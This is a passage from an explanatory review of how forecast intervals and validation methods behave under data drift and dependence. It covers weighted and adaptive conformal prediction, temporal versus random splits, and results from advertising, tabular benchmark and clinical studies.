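The natural remedy is to give recent residuals more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved how much coverage such an interval can lose. The analyst chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each residual, without looking at the data. The new case gets a weight of 1, and because its residual is still unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The margin is then the smallest residual for which that residual and all smaller ones carry a share 1 − α of the total weight. The theorem states that

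coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i × d_TV(R, R^i)

Here w̃_i is the weight of case i divided by the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case. R is the list of all n + 1 residuals, and R^i is the same list after swapping the new case and case i.

The total variation distance between two distributions, written d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

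The proof extends the ranking argument. A residual is "strange" if it lies beyond the weighted cut-off, so strange residuals carry at most a share α of the weight. If the data are exchangeable, swapping the new case with any other leaves every case's chance of being strange unchanged. Without exchangeability, a swap can change that chance by at most the total variation distance between the original and swapped lists of residuals. The interval's coverage can therefore fall by at most the weighted sum of these distances.

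The theorem makes no assumptions about how the data arose. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full coverage guarantee holds, so weighting does not lower the guaranteed coverage. The distances are measured on residuals rather than raw data. If a hospital starts receiving patients from new postcodes, but the model does not use postcodes and its errors stay the same, coverage is unaffected.

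### How much slow drift can cost

Barber and colleagues apply the theorem to slow drift. Suppose the cases are independent, and the distribution moves by at most ε per step, so that a case k steps old is at most kε away from the new one. Let the weights decay by a factor r per step, so that a case k steps old has a weight of r^k. For independent cases, trading places changes the list by at most twice the distance between the two cases. The loss is therefore at most 2ε times the weighted average age of the data, which gives

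lost coverage ≤ 2ε/(1 − r)

With equal weights, the average age of 500 residuals is about 250 steps. The results below are for a drift of ε = 0.001 per step.

| Weights on 500 residuals | Total weight of the residuals | Most coverage that can be lost | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 0.50 | 40% |
| r = 0.99 | about 98 | 0.20 | 70% |
| r = 0.9 | about 9 | 0.02 | 88% |

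The last row leaves hardly any data, although it looks best. With r = 0.9 and a finite record, the residuals have a total weight of just under nine and the new case adds one, so the new case holds slightly more than a tenth of the total. Oancea (2026) points out in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* that the interval becomes infinitely wide once the new case's share exceeds α, so the 90% interval is infinite here. Raising r to 0.91 makes it finite, but the margin is then close to the largest recent residual.

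So 1 − r must stay below α, which means this bound can never fall below 2ε/α. For a 90% interval with ε = 0.001, this minimum is the 0.02 in the table. For a 99% interval it is 0.2, so an interval that should miss 1 outcome in 100 might miss 21. Faster drift soon makes the bound useless. In the 40-year warming example, the yearly step is a distance of about 0.05, and with r = 0.9 the bound is above 1.

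After a sudden break, the guarantee improves as new data arrive. Barber and colleagues show that if the last break was k steps ago and nothing has changed since, the loss of coverage is at most r^k. With r = 0.99, that bound is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 300. Under steady drift, the guarantee does not improve in this way, because older data keep going out of date as new data arrive.

The actual loss of coverage may be far smaller than these limits, which cover the worst case, where all of the change pushes outcomes outside the interval. Drift can also raise coverage. If the errors in the ten-year example had shrunk from 1.9 to 1.0 and then to 0.9, the margin of 2.43 would have covered over 99% of outcomes in year 11. Barber and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance, without further assumptions, whether drift will raise or lower coverage.

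In practice, forecasters rarely know ε. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. That is reasonable, but without a value for ε the forecaster can't state what coverage the weights guarantee. Barber and colleagues say it is an open question whether forecasters could use the data to detect a large loss of coverage in advance.

### What happened in the experiments

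Barber and colleagues tested the weights on simulated data and on electricity records. They used full conformal prediction, a slower version that refits the model for each candidate outcome instead of setting data aside. The same theorem covers both versions. At each step they forecast only the next case, aiming for 90% coverage. The weighted methods used r = 0.99.

The simulations had 2,000 cases with four inputs. In the drifting version, the effects of the inputs changed linearly from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 1). The electricity data came from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, and the task was to use prices and demand to predict the amount of power transferred between them. The table gives coverage, with the average interval width in brackets.

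| Data | No weights | Weighted residuals | Weighted residuals and weighted fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no drift | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

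The 83.8% is an average over the whole simulation. Coverage without weights declined gradually as the drift accumulated, so by the end it was below this average. Weighting the residuals recovered most of the loss by widening the intervals. Also giving recent cases more weight when fitting the model did better, with narrower intervals, because the model then followed the drift.

Shuffling the electricity data, with the cases and method unchanged, raised coverage without weights from 85.2% to 89.9%. An analyst who tested these intervals on shuffled data would have found nothing wrong. The electricity record isn't a clean example of slow drift, though, because most of the shortfall came in a long middle stretch when the transfers were noisier, and coverage then recovered.

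Weights helped less in a test on the 2020 US presidential election, where the training and test data differed by place rather than time. Models fitted on counties in the Eastern time zone predicted the change in the Democratic vote elsewhere. With least-squares models, coverage was 74.3% without weights and 82.0% to 84.0% with them, still short of 90%.

### Dependence without drift

Split conformal prediction often works well on time series. This seems odd because neighbouring values usually resemble each other, so the data are far from exchangeable even without drift. Barber and Pananjady (2025) try to explain why it works in *Predictive inference for time series*.

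They began with a simulation in which each error was the sum of the latest random shock and the t shocks before it. Errors more than t steps apart therefore had nothing in common. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n, where n is the number of residuals. They then proved a bound for stationary series, in which every stretch has the same distribution as every other stretch of the same length. For a model fitted on separate data that makes each forecast from that case's inputs alone,

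lost coverage ≤ τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for any gap τ the analyst cares to choose. The coefficient β(τ) is a total variation distance that measures how far the series before a gap of τ steps is from being independent of the series after it. In the simulation, β is zero once τ reaches t, so the loss is at most t/(n + 1). With t = 10 and 1,000 residuals, that is one percentage point. Earlier theory gave a loss of order √(t/n), which would be about ten points.

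This is because only the last few residuals are strongly related to the new one. Deleting ten residuals from a list of 1,000 barely changes its 90th percentile, and the remaining 990 are almost independent of the new case. Barber and Pananjady also constructed series for which the loss of coverage is a fixed fraction of the bound, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

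A random holdout still has the problem of near-duplicate neighbours. When Barber and Pananjady use one series both to fit the model and to collect residuals, they fit on the first part and take the residuals from the later part. The residuals then come from real forecasts, except for a few just after the split that are still close to the fitting data.

The result also concerns coverage averaged over all the ways the data could have turned out, and dependence between errors makes misses cluster. In the simulation with t = 10, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 10/11. If yesterday's error was at the edge of a 90% interval, today's has a 36% chance of falling outside, even though the overall miss rate is close to 10%.

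Unlike dependence, drift violates stationarity, and its bound grows with more data. In the simulation, going from 500 to 1,000 residuals roughly halves the bound for dependence. For independent cases that drift by ε per step, the same change doubles the bound for equal weights, from 500ε to 1,000ε. A forecaster should therefore use a long history for a dependent but stationary series and favour recent data for a drifting one.

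Even for a stationary series, the bound is useful only if the record is much longer than the time over which observations remain dependent. If the data cover only part of a long cycle, t is larger than n and the bound is uninformative.

### Correcting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Instead of assuming that drift is slow, a forecaster can watch for misses and adjust. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for doing so. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate α_t, builds each interval from the 1 − α_t quantile of past residuals, and updates the rate after seeing the outcome:

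α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. With a target miss rate of 10%, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens later intervals. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the next interval is infinitely wide and is certain to contain the outcome.

Adding up the updates over any stretch of m forecasts gives an exact count:

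misses = αm + (α_start − α_end)/γ

Because α_t cannot go below −γ or above 1 + γ, the last term stays bounded as m grows. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches α for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose, without any assumption about drift or dependence.

Gibbs and Candès tried the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, refitting a standard volatility model on the latest 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. Coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce when they used the rule, but at times strayed far from 90% when they didn't, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They show four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the method without the rule had clearly failed on them, but report that the rule did well on all 12.

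The guarantee takes a long time to become precise. With α_1 = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005, it ensures that the average miss rate is within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years of trading days. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the intervals swing between too narrow and too wide. Gibbs and Candès found in theory that the best step size grows with the speed of the drift, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

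The guarantee also implies little about coverage in any particular period. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage in the long run by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. The adaptive rule is much more sensible, but starting from α_t = 0.1, it still allows up to 23 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. If a quiet spell has first raised α_t to 0.3, it allows up to 67. A run of 23 misses lasts 23 days when forecasts are daily, but 23 years when they are yearly.

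Slow drift has a much smaller effect. If errors grow so gradually that α_t has to fall from 0.10 to 0.05 over 1,000 forecasts, the formula above gives 110 misses instead of 100. However, the rule needs outcomes soon after each forecast, so it is of little use for ten-year risks.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, also distinguish the average miss rate over time from coverage at each forecast date. This distinction matters in practice. In Oancea's comparison of methods on 48 economic and financial series, one newer adaptive method gave narrower intervals but fell below its stated coverage on 20 of the series.

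### A bound for models that keep updating

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) returns to guarantees for a single forecast, this time for a model that changes with every new case. Each case tests the current model before helping to train it, as Dawid's prequential approach requires. To decide whether a possible outcome belongs in the next interval, the method compares it with every past case, using the model as it stood just before that case arrived. With 99 past cases and a 90% target, the outcome is in the interval if it looks more unusual than the past case in fewer than 90 of the 99 comparisons.

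All the data are used for fitting, but the guarantee is weaker. For exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval. Cheng and colleagues constructed examples with coverage arbitrarily close to that limit. They also proved that coverage approaches the nominal level if the model stabilizes, and in their linear-regression simulation coverage was extremely close to nominal.

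For independent cases under drift, they proved that

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − (2/n) Σ d_TV(P_i, P_{n+1})

where P_i is the distribution of case i and P_{n+1} that of the new case. All past cases count equally, so old ones never fade. With a drift of 0.001 per step, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 90% interval is about 70% after 100 cases and 30% after 500.

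## Simulations and time-series collections where the right answer is known

A holdout gives an estimate of a model's future error, which nobody can check until later data arrive. To avoid the wait, researchers set aside the last stretch of an existing record and estimate the model's error from the earlier part alone. They then refit the model on all of the earlier part and measure its actual error on the stretch they set aside. The estimate is optimistic if it is below the actual error and pessimistic if it is above. In a simulation, researchers can also control whether and how fast conditions drift.

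### Stationary and non-stationary series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, ran this kind of test on 62 real series, including river flows, share prices, air pollution and hospital energy use. They estimated the error of one-step-ahead forecasts from the first 70% of each series, then measured the actual error on the last 30%. Their main model was a rule-based regression, and two other types of model led to similar conclusions.

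They compared 11 ways of estimating the error. Four were forms of ten-fold cross-validation. One used random folds, one used blocks of neighbouring cases, and two also removed the test cases' neighbours from the fitting data. The other seven always tested the model on later data than it was fitted on. These were a single temporal holdout, five versions of the rolling origin, and a repeated holdout. The repeated holdout chose ten cut-off dates at random, fitted the model on a window before each date and tested it on a shorter window after it.

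Cerqueira and colleagues first simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three processes without drift. Bergmeir and co-authors had earlier used the same processes and found cross-validation more accurate than a single temporal holdout. Cerqueira and colleagues found the same, but they point out that the comparison is uneven because cross-validation averages several tests and the holdout is only one. Time-ordered methods that also averaged several tests did better, though not consistently. A rolling origin with a gap ranked first when each value depended on the previous three, but when each value depended on the two latest random shocks, cross-validation ranked first and the rolling origins ranked last.

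On the real series, the repeated holdout and the single temporal holdout ranked best. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the forecast error, and the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. The researchers then used a statistical test to divide the series into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary. Random cross-validation ranked first on the stationary series but was among the worst methods on the non-stationary ones, where the two holdouts ranked best. The repeated holdout came second on the stationary series, so a forecaster who can't tell whether a series is stationary loses little by using it.

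Theory predicts this reversal, but the result isn't a clean test of slow drift. Where a series had a trend, the researchers first replaced each value with its change from the previous value, which turns a steady trend into a constant. They tested for stationarity only after this step, so the "non-stationary" series were mostly ones whose variability or short-term patterns changed. Some also cover very short periods. Three record water use in Porto every half hour from November 2015 to January 2016, when Christmas alone could have changed the pattern. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, nine of the 31 stationary series are share prices of aerospace companies.

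Ranks also don't show how large the errors are, which a forecaster needs to know when deciding whether to trust a random holdout. In a separate comparison that treated differences of up to 2.5% as ties, the repeated holdout was still generally more likely to beat another method than to lose to it, but that doesn't show the size of the errors either.

### Tweets in 13 languages

Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, report such numbers for a different task. They used about 1.4 million tweets that native speakers had labelled negative, neutral or positive. In each language they fitted a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets and tested it on the next 10,000, then fitted it on the first 20,000 and tested it on the next 10,000, and so on. This produced 138 scores on later tweets to compare with estimates from the fitting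 data. The score was Krippendorff's Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Random cross-validation overestimated the score by 0.046 in the median language. Two versions of blocked cross-validation overestimated it by 0.009 and 0.013, and three time-ordered procedures underestimated it by 0.020 to 0.031. The actual scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.55, so these errors are mostly modest. Albanian was an exception, because its actual scores were between 0.08 and 0.21 and random cross-validation typically overestimated them by 0.21.

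The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the best blocked procedure and the best time-ordered one, but random cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation. This suggests that near-duplicates, such as retweets, replies and posts about the same day's news, caused most of the optimism, because blocking separates most near-duplicates from the test tweets but does little about slow drift.

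The time-ordered procedures underestimated the score partly because they fitted models to fewer tweets than the final model used, and more data helped a lot in some languages. In English, the actual score rose from 0.41 to 0.53 as the fitting data grew from 10,000 tweets to 80,000, and all six procedures gave estimates below the actual score. In Portuguese, the typical estimate was too low because most of the test batches came while the score was recovering from an abrupt change of topic. The score fell from 0.43 to 0.18 between one batch and the next, which no procedure could have predicted, and then gradually climbed to 0.47.

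### Ten seasons of steady drift

Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, simulated the kind of drift that the 62 series lacked. The outcome depended on three of five inputs. Its baseline level, the amount of noise and the averages of the three useful inputs could all change linearly over time. The researchers divided the period into ten "seasons", using the first eight as the record and the last two as the future. They varied the strength of the drift and the size of the record, from 100 to 3,000 observations, and tested linear models and random forests.

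They compared three ways of estimating the mean squared error: random cross-validation, a rolling origin that tested one season at a time, and a temporal holdout that fitted on seasons 1 to 7 and tested on season 8. They also tried versions of the last two that skipped a season between fitting and testing, to look further ahead. They measured the actual error on 200,000 new observations.

Random cross-validation and the rolling origin were too optimistic in most settings. The temporal holdout was mostly unbiased for the period immediately after the record, but the actual error rose quickly after that. Skipping a season gave realistic estimates for slightly further ahead in many settings and mildly optimistic estimates in others.

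A simplified version of their design shows where these biases come from and how large they can be. Suppose only the baseline drifts. It rises by 0.25 each season, and the noise variance stays at 1. A linear model estimates the effects of the inputs perfectly but, like the simple hospital model, uses the average baseline of the seasons it was fitted on. When the model is fitted on seasons 1 to 7, its forecasts for season 8 are on average 1 unit too low, so the mean squared error is about 2, with 1 from noise and 1 from drift.

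| | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| *Estimates* | |
| Random cross-validation on seasons 1–8 | 1.33 |
| Rolling origin, testing seasons 2–8 in turn | 1.46 |
| Fit on seasons 1–7, test on season 8 | 2.01 |
| Fit on seasons 1–6, test on season 8 | 2.27 |
| *Actual error of the model fitted on seasons 1–8* | |
| At the end of season 8 | 2.00 |
| During season 9 | 2.27 |
| During season 10 | 2.90 |

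The rolling origin underestimates the error here because it averages its last error, 2.01, with smaller ones from early tests, before the baseline had moved much. But in settings with little or no drift, Hornung and colleagues found that it notably overestimated the error, because its early models had so little data.

The temporal holdout's estimates are noisy because they rest on few observations. With 100 observations spread over eight seasons, only about 12 fall in the last one, so the estimate of 2.01 in the simplified example would have a standard error of about 0.7. Random cross-validation gives a steadier estimate, but it understates the error in season 9 by 0.94. In their own simulation, Hornung and colleagues also found that the temporal holdout's estimates varied more but were much closer to the actual errors.

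The type of drift also mattered. When only the inputs drifted, random cross-validation was optimistic for random forests, which can't extrapolate, but not for linear models, because the true relation was a straight line that continued unchanged into the new range of inputs. This result is a good reason not to treat drift in the inputs alone as harmless, as researchers often do.

Because the researchers set the drift themselves, they can attribute the optimism to it, which is hard to do with the 62 real series. But they also chose to keep the drift going at the same rate through season 10. If it had stopped after season 8, the error would not have kept rising.

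### Coverage when the drift is known

Underestimating the error makes intervals too narrow. In the simplified example, a margin of 1.90 on either side of the forecast covers 90% of outcomes in random cross-validation, but about 78% in season 9 and 70% in season 10. Setting the margin from the season 8 errors of a model fitted on seasons 1 to 7 gives 2.29. With the refitted model, this wider margin covers about 88% of outcomes in season 9 and 82% in season 10.

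In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated series of 900 values, repeating each experiment 50 times. They fitted a simple model on the first 300 values, took residuals from the next 300 and tested 90% intervals on the last 300. Split conformal prediction covered close to 90% of outcomes in three kinds of stationary series. In a fourth kind, the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period, and coverage fell to about 84%.

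This was a fairly mild failure, since forecasts that stayed at the old mean would have covered only about 74%. The model in the experiment used recent values as inputs, so its forecasts probably rose part of the way toward the new mean after the jump.

Using only the 50 latest residuals lowered coverage further, to 81%. All 50 came from before the jump, so they were no more relevant than the older ones. The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès kept coverage near 90%, as did a method that keeps replacing old residuals with new ones. Both update using outcomes from after the jump. Two schemes that gave recent residuals more weight also reached about 90%, which is puzzling because Stocker and colleagues describe them as also using only residuals from before the jump.

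In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) simulated 12 scenarios, including steady drift, sudden shifts and no change, and ran each one 100 times with 90% intervals. Six adaptive methods covered between 89.5% and 90.1% of outcomes in every scenario. The researchers report that their own method did not produce narrower intervals than the adaptive rule. Their earlier preprint had reported intervals 28% and 42% narrower because it centred those intervals on a different forecast from the one used for the rival methods.

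One of their scenarios had two stable phases followed by a drifting one. A method that kept its target miss rate fixed but drew its residuals from a moving window covered 89.6% of outcomes in each stable phase and 87.2% in the drifting phase. The adaptive rule covered about 90% in all three. So the moving window alone prevented most of the loss of coverage, and learning from misses prevented the rest.

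Coverage can be accurate on average but far off in particular periods. In another scenario, the series alternated between a quiet state and a noisy one. With a small step size, the adaptive rule covered 90.0% of outcomes overall, but 98.4% in one state and only 81.2% in the other. A larger step size brought these two rates closer together, to 93.7% and 85.7%. The researchers could measure the difference easily because they had programmed the switches. With real data, an analyst would first have to work out when the state had changed.

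Opoku and Banahene also measured how coverage changes when the residuals are never updated, using real data on household electricity use, temperatures in Dallas and share-price movements. They tested three forecasting models on each series, for nine cases in total. When they froze the residuals at the start of the test period and kept the target miss rate fixed, coverage fell by up to 25.7 percentage points. When they let the target miss rate adapt, the largest loss was 10.2 points. Slow drift may not be the cause, though, because the frozen temperature residuals came from at most 90 days and so could not represent a whole year.

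### How realistic is simulated drift?

Simulated drift has a known cause and speed, but real drift may look different. Hornung and colleagues say realistic scenarios are hard to design because nobody has compiled an overview, based on real data, of how drift usually appears in applications. Linear drift is convenient to simulate, but real trends can slow down, speed up or reverse.

Some researchers compromise by adding artificial changes to real data. Žliobaitė proposed reordering real records to create sudden, gradual or recurring changes. Hornung and colleagues object that it is hard to tell whether the resulting drift is realistic for a given application, whereas a test in the original order uses changes that actually happened.

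Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffle a real dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduce a change, such as swapping the labels of two classes, at a random point. This keeps the complexity of real inputs while making the timing of the change known. However, they designed the framework to compare drift detection methods, and it covers only sudden changes and gradual handovers from one distribution to another, not a single process that keeps moving slowly in one direction.

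## Real datasets tested with random and time-ordered splits

With real data, nobody controls the drift or knows its speed, but researchers can still split the same records randomly and by time and compare the results. Most who do this measure accuracy or ranking, and only a few measure calibration.

### Ten days of advertisements

One of the most thorough comparisons of calibration comes from online advertising. Software that bids for advertising space multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the click's value, so forecasts that are too high lead to overpaying even if the model ranks advertisements well. Liu used a public log of 40.4 million impressions (single showings of an advertisement to one person) from 21 to 30 October 2014. About 17% led to a click.

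Liu fitted a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2. For the temporal test, Liu trained each model on five days, Tuesday to Saturday, and tested its forecasts for each of the next four days. Liu then repeated the test with both periods moved one day later. For the random test, Liu drew both the training and test cases from all ten days. Liu ran everything three times from different random starting points.

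The table gives each model's ECE on the random test as a percentage of its ECE on the nearest future day. A value below 100% means the random split made the model look better calibrated.

| Model | First cut-off, three runs | Second cut-off, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 55%, 59%, 62% | 52% |
| DeepFM | 55%, 61%, 89% | 96% |
| DCN-v2 | 74%, 104%, 58% | 117% |

In the main run, the logistic regression's ECE was 0.51 percentage points on the random test and 0.92 on the Sunday after the first cut-off. The ratio of the two errors was similar in the other two runs. The neural networks' ratios changed so much from run to run that Liu draws no conclusion from them.

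At the second cut-off, the random split's ECE for logistic regression was still only about half the temporal split's, even though the fitting sets were nearly equal in size. The amount of fitting data therefore can't explain the difference. The random split's AUC advantage had disappeared at this cut-off, so comparing only the AUCs would have missed the difference in calibration.

The random split had the lower ECE in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, test day and cut-off in the main run, and in 20 and 23 of them in the other two runs. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent comparisons would be, because within a run Liu compared all eight of a model's daily scores with the same random-test score, and three of the calendar days appear at both cut-offs.

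The comparison is also uneven because each temporal score covers one day, while the random test set pools ten. Errors on different days can therefore cancel out in the random test. Liu's daily figures give an idea of how large this effect could be. After the first cut-off, DeepFM's forecasts were on average 0.33 points too low on Sunday, 0.49 too low on Monday, 0.27 too high on Tuesday and 0.48 too high on Wednesday. The average size of these errors, weighted by impressions, is 0.38 points, but over the four days together the forecasts were only 0.04 points too high. So a temporal holdout can hide errors in the same way if the analyst pools several days into one score.

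None of these errors is large next to a click rate of 17%. Liu also replayed the impressions through a simulated auction, in which correcting the forecasts changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Changes of about this size are expected in theory. When the winner pays the competing price, a slightly wrong bid changes the result only if it is close to that price, and winning or losing then makes little difference to profit.

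### Error did not grow with distance

Liu expected calibration to get worse as the test day moved further from the fitting data, but it didn't. These are the logistic regression's ECEs in percentage points, averaged over the three runs:

| | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Tuesday to Saturday | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.57 | – |
| Fitted Wednesday to Sunday | – | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.07 |

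At the first cut-off, the furthest day had the lowest error. The model with fresher data also did worse on both Tuesday and Wednesday, which is the opposite of what steady drift would produce. (Monday isn't a fair comparison, because Liu left out its first six hours at the second cut-off.)

The day of the week may explain part of this. The first fitting period included no Sunday or Monday, and the model did badly on both. But at the second cut-off, the model did worst on Thursday, which that fitting period included. With ten days of data, Liu could not separate the effects of weekday, date and distance.

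Ten days are also far too short to show slow, long-term drift. If a click rate fell by 0.4 points a year, like the complication rate in the hospital example, it would fall by about 0.01 points in ten days. The click rate in Liu's data fell by 2.9 points between Monday and Tuesday. The study is therefore evidence that a random split can understate calibration error when conditions vary from day to day, but it can't show how large the understatement would be after several years of slow change, or whether error would grow steadily over that time.

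### When recent corrections do harm

Liu also tested whether recalibrating on very recent data would fix the forecasts, using isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's scores, so it has only two parameters to estimate. For each test day, Liu fitted both corrections on the six hours of data just before the test period. Three models, eight test days and two methods gave 48 corrections in each run.

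Some corrections worked very well. Isotonic regression cut DCN-v2's ECE on the first Monday from 0.98 points to 0.38. But 16 of the 48 made calibration worse, as did 14 and 17 in the other two runs. In the worst case, Platt scaling raised the logistic regression's ECE on Wednesday from 0.54 points to 1.12.

Liu's explanation is that the model's error in those six hours often differed from its error on the test day. For most test days, the six hours were the previous evening, when the mix of advertisements and the people seeing them may differ from those of a full day. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because each six-hour period contained between 620,000 and a million impressions, more than enough to estimate two numbers accurately.

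To see how this does harm, let s be the average error (forecast minus observed rate) in the hours used to fit the correction, and t the average error on the test day. The correction removes s, so the error that remains is about t − s. The forecasts get worse if

|t − s| > |t|

This happens whenever s and t have opposite signs. It also happens when they have the same sign but s is more than twice as large as t, because the correction then overshoots.

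| Logistic regression forecasts | s | t | t − s | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, first cut-off, isotonic | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Wednesday, first cut-off, Platt | −0.71 | +0.31 | +1.02 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| Thursday, second cut-off, Platt | −1.34 | −0.58 | +0.76 | 1.08 | 1.32 |

On Tuesday evening the model forecast too few clicks, so the correction raised its forecasts. On Wednesday the model's forecasts were already too high. On Thursday the correction was in the right direction but too large.

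In the main run, this rule correctly sorted 42 of the 48 corrections into harmful and harmless, compared with 32 for guessing that none would do harm. It did better in another run, with 46 against 34, but barely beat the guess in the third, with 33 against 31. So a mismatch in average error explains much of the harm but not all of it. The rule can't be used in advance, because it needs the error on a day that hasn't happened yet. Liu tried using the size of the ECE in the fitting hours to decide whether to correct the forecasts, but the threshold that suited the first cut-off brought no clear benefit at the second.

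Longer fitting periods gave better corrections, but only up to a certain length. Liu left out the nearest day at each cut-off to keep the test data fixed, leaving 36 corrections in each run.

| Hours used to fit the correction | Harmful corrections out of 36, three runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 15, 18 |
| 3 | 16, 16, 20 |
| 6 | 13, 14, 17 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 |
| 24 | 9, 11, 11 |

To separate the effect of more hours from that of more impressions, Liu thinned the 12-hour data to the number of impressions in a single hour, about 5% of the total. The thinned data still produced 88% of the improvement from one hour to twelve. The number of different hours may therefore matter more than the number of impressions, since impressions from the same evening share that evening's peculiarities. Using 24 hours did worse than using 12, but Liu could not tell whether this was because the extra hours were older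 or because they were night and morning hours.

The rate of harm probably doesn't carry over to slow drift, because the errors in Liu's data were much more erratic. In the hospital example, the model's forecasts were 1.8 points too high in year 10 and, if the fall continued, would be 2.2 points too high in year 11. A correction fitted on year 10 would leave an error of 0.4 points. When change is steady, s and t have the same sign and nearly the same size, so corrections go wrong mainly because of noise or a change in the trend.

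A random split can also make a correction look more effective than it will be on later data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines large, general-purpose forecasting models. Isotonic regression improved calibration in 80% of cases under a random split but in 62% under a chronological one, probably because the random split mixes the fitting and test periods. Even in the chronological test, the correction mainly removed error measured across all forecast distances pooled together, while the largest error at any single distance improved much less.

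Errors in other fields can be larger than the small percentage-point errors Liu found. In *Split the Labor*, a correction fitted on the training period also failed on later data. For one tenth of the forecasts, the average predicted probability was about 2%, but the event happened 9% of the time. The researchers decided to use their model's scores only as rankings until they had tried a correction that allowed for the shift.

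### The split can change which model wins

In 2024, *TabReD* reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tabular data. Of those without other faults, 53 came from records collected over time and might contain drift, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-based split. The researchers therefore assembled eight datasets with dates, on subjects including house prices, loan defaults, delivery times and the weather. Four came from past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and four were new datasets from a large technology company.

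They tested four models on three time-based splits and three random splits of each dataset, and averaged the results over 15 starting points. Scores were generally worse on the time-based splits, and the models ranked differently. XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets.

TabR, a neural network that looks up similar cases in its training data, had a larger reversal. On random splits it beat a plain neural network at predicting restaurant cooking times and whether customers would accept an insurance plan. In the collection's main time-based tests, it did slightly worse than the plain network on both. The researchers suggest that old cases become less useful for predicting new ones as conditions drift. A random split hides this weakness because the model can look up cases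 from the same week as the test case.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a Canadian Coast Guard ship, using sensor records taken once a second. Under a random split and ten further random splits, all six models scored about as well on test data as on training data. When the researchers tested the models on the last 20% of the record, the tree-based models' test scores fell far below their training scores, and the ranking of the two model families reversed. Near-duplicate records could explain much of this even without drift, because the training data nearly always include a record from one second before or after a random test record.

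Both comparisons kept the proportions of fitting and test data the same, so the size of the fitting set doesn't explain the difference in results. But neither supports a conclusion about calibration. *TabReD* scored its models by AUC, which ignores the actual probabilities, and by root mean squared error, which combines several kinds of error and doesn't test whether a stated range or probability is right.

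### Clinical models tested both ways

Three medical papers from 2026, each using records from a single hospital in China, report results on both a random holdout and later patients. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hospital admission, decline or death among people with several chronic diseases. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates which cancer patients were highly uncertain about their illness, as measured by a questionnaire. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts live births from IVF.

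| Forecast | Later test cases | AUC, random and later | Calibration on random holdout | Calibration on later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline in older adults | 172 | 0.826, 0.819 | slope 0.98 | slope 0.94 |
| Illness uncertainty | 290 | 0.724, 0.663 | passed test (p = 0.078) | failed test (p < 0.001) |
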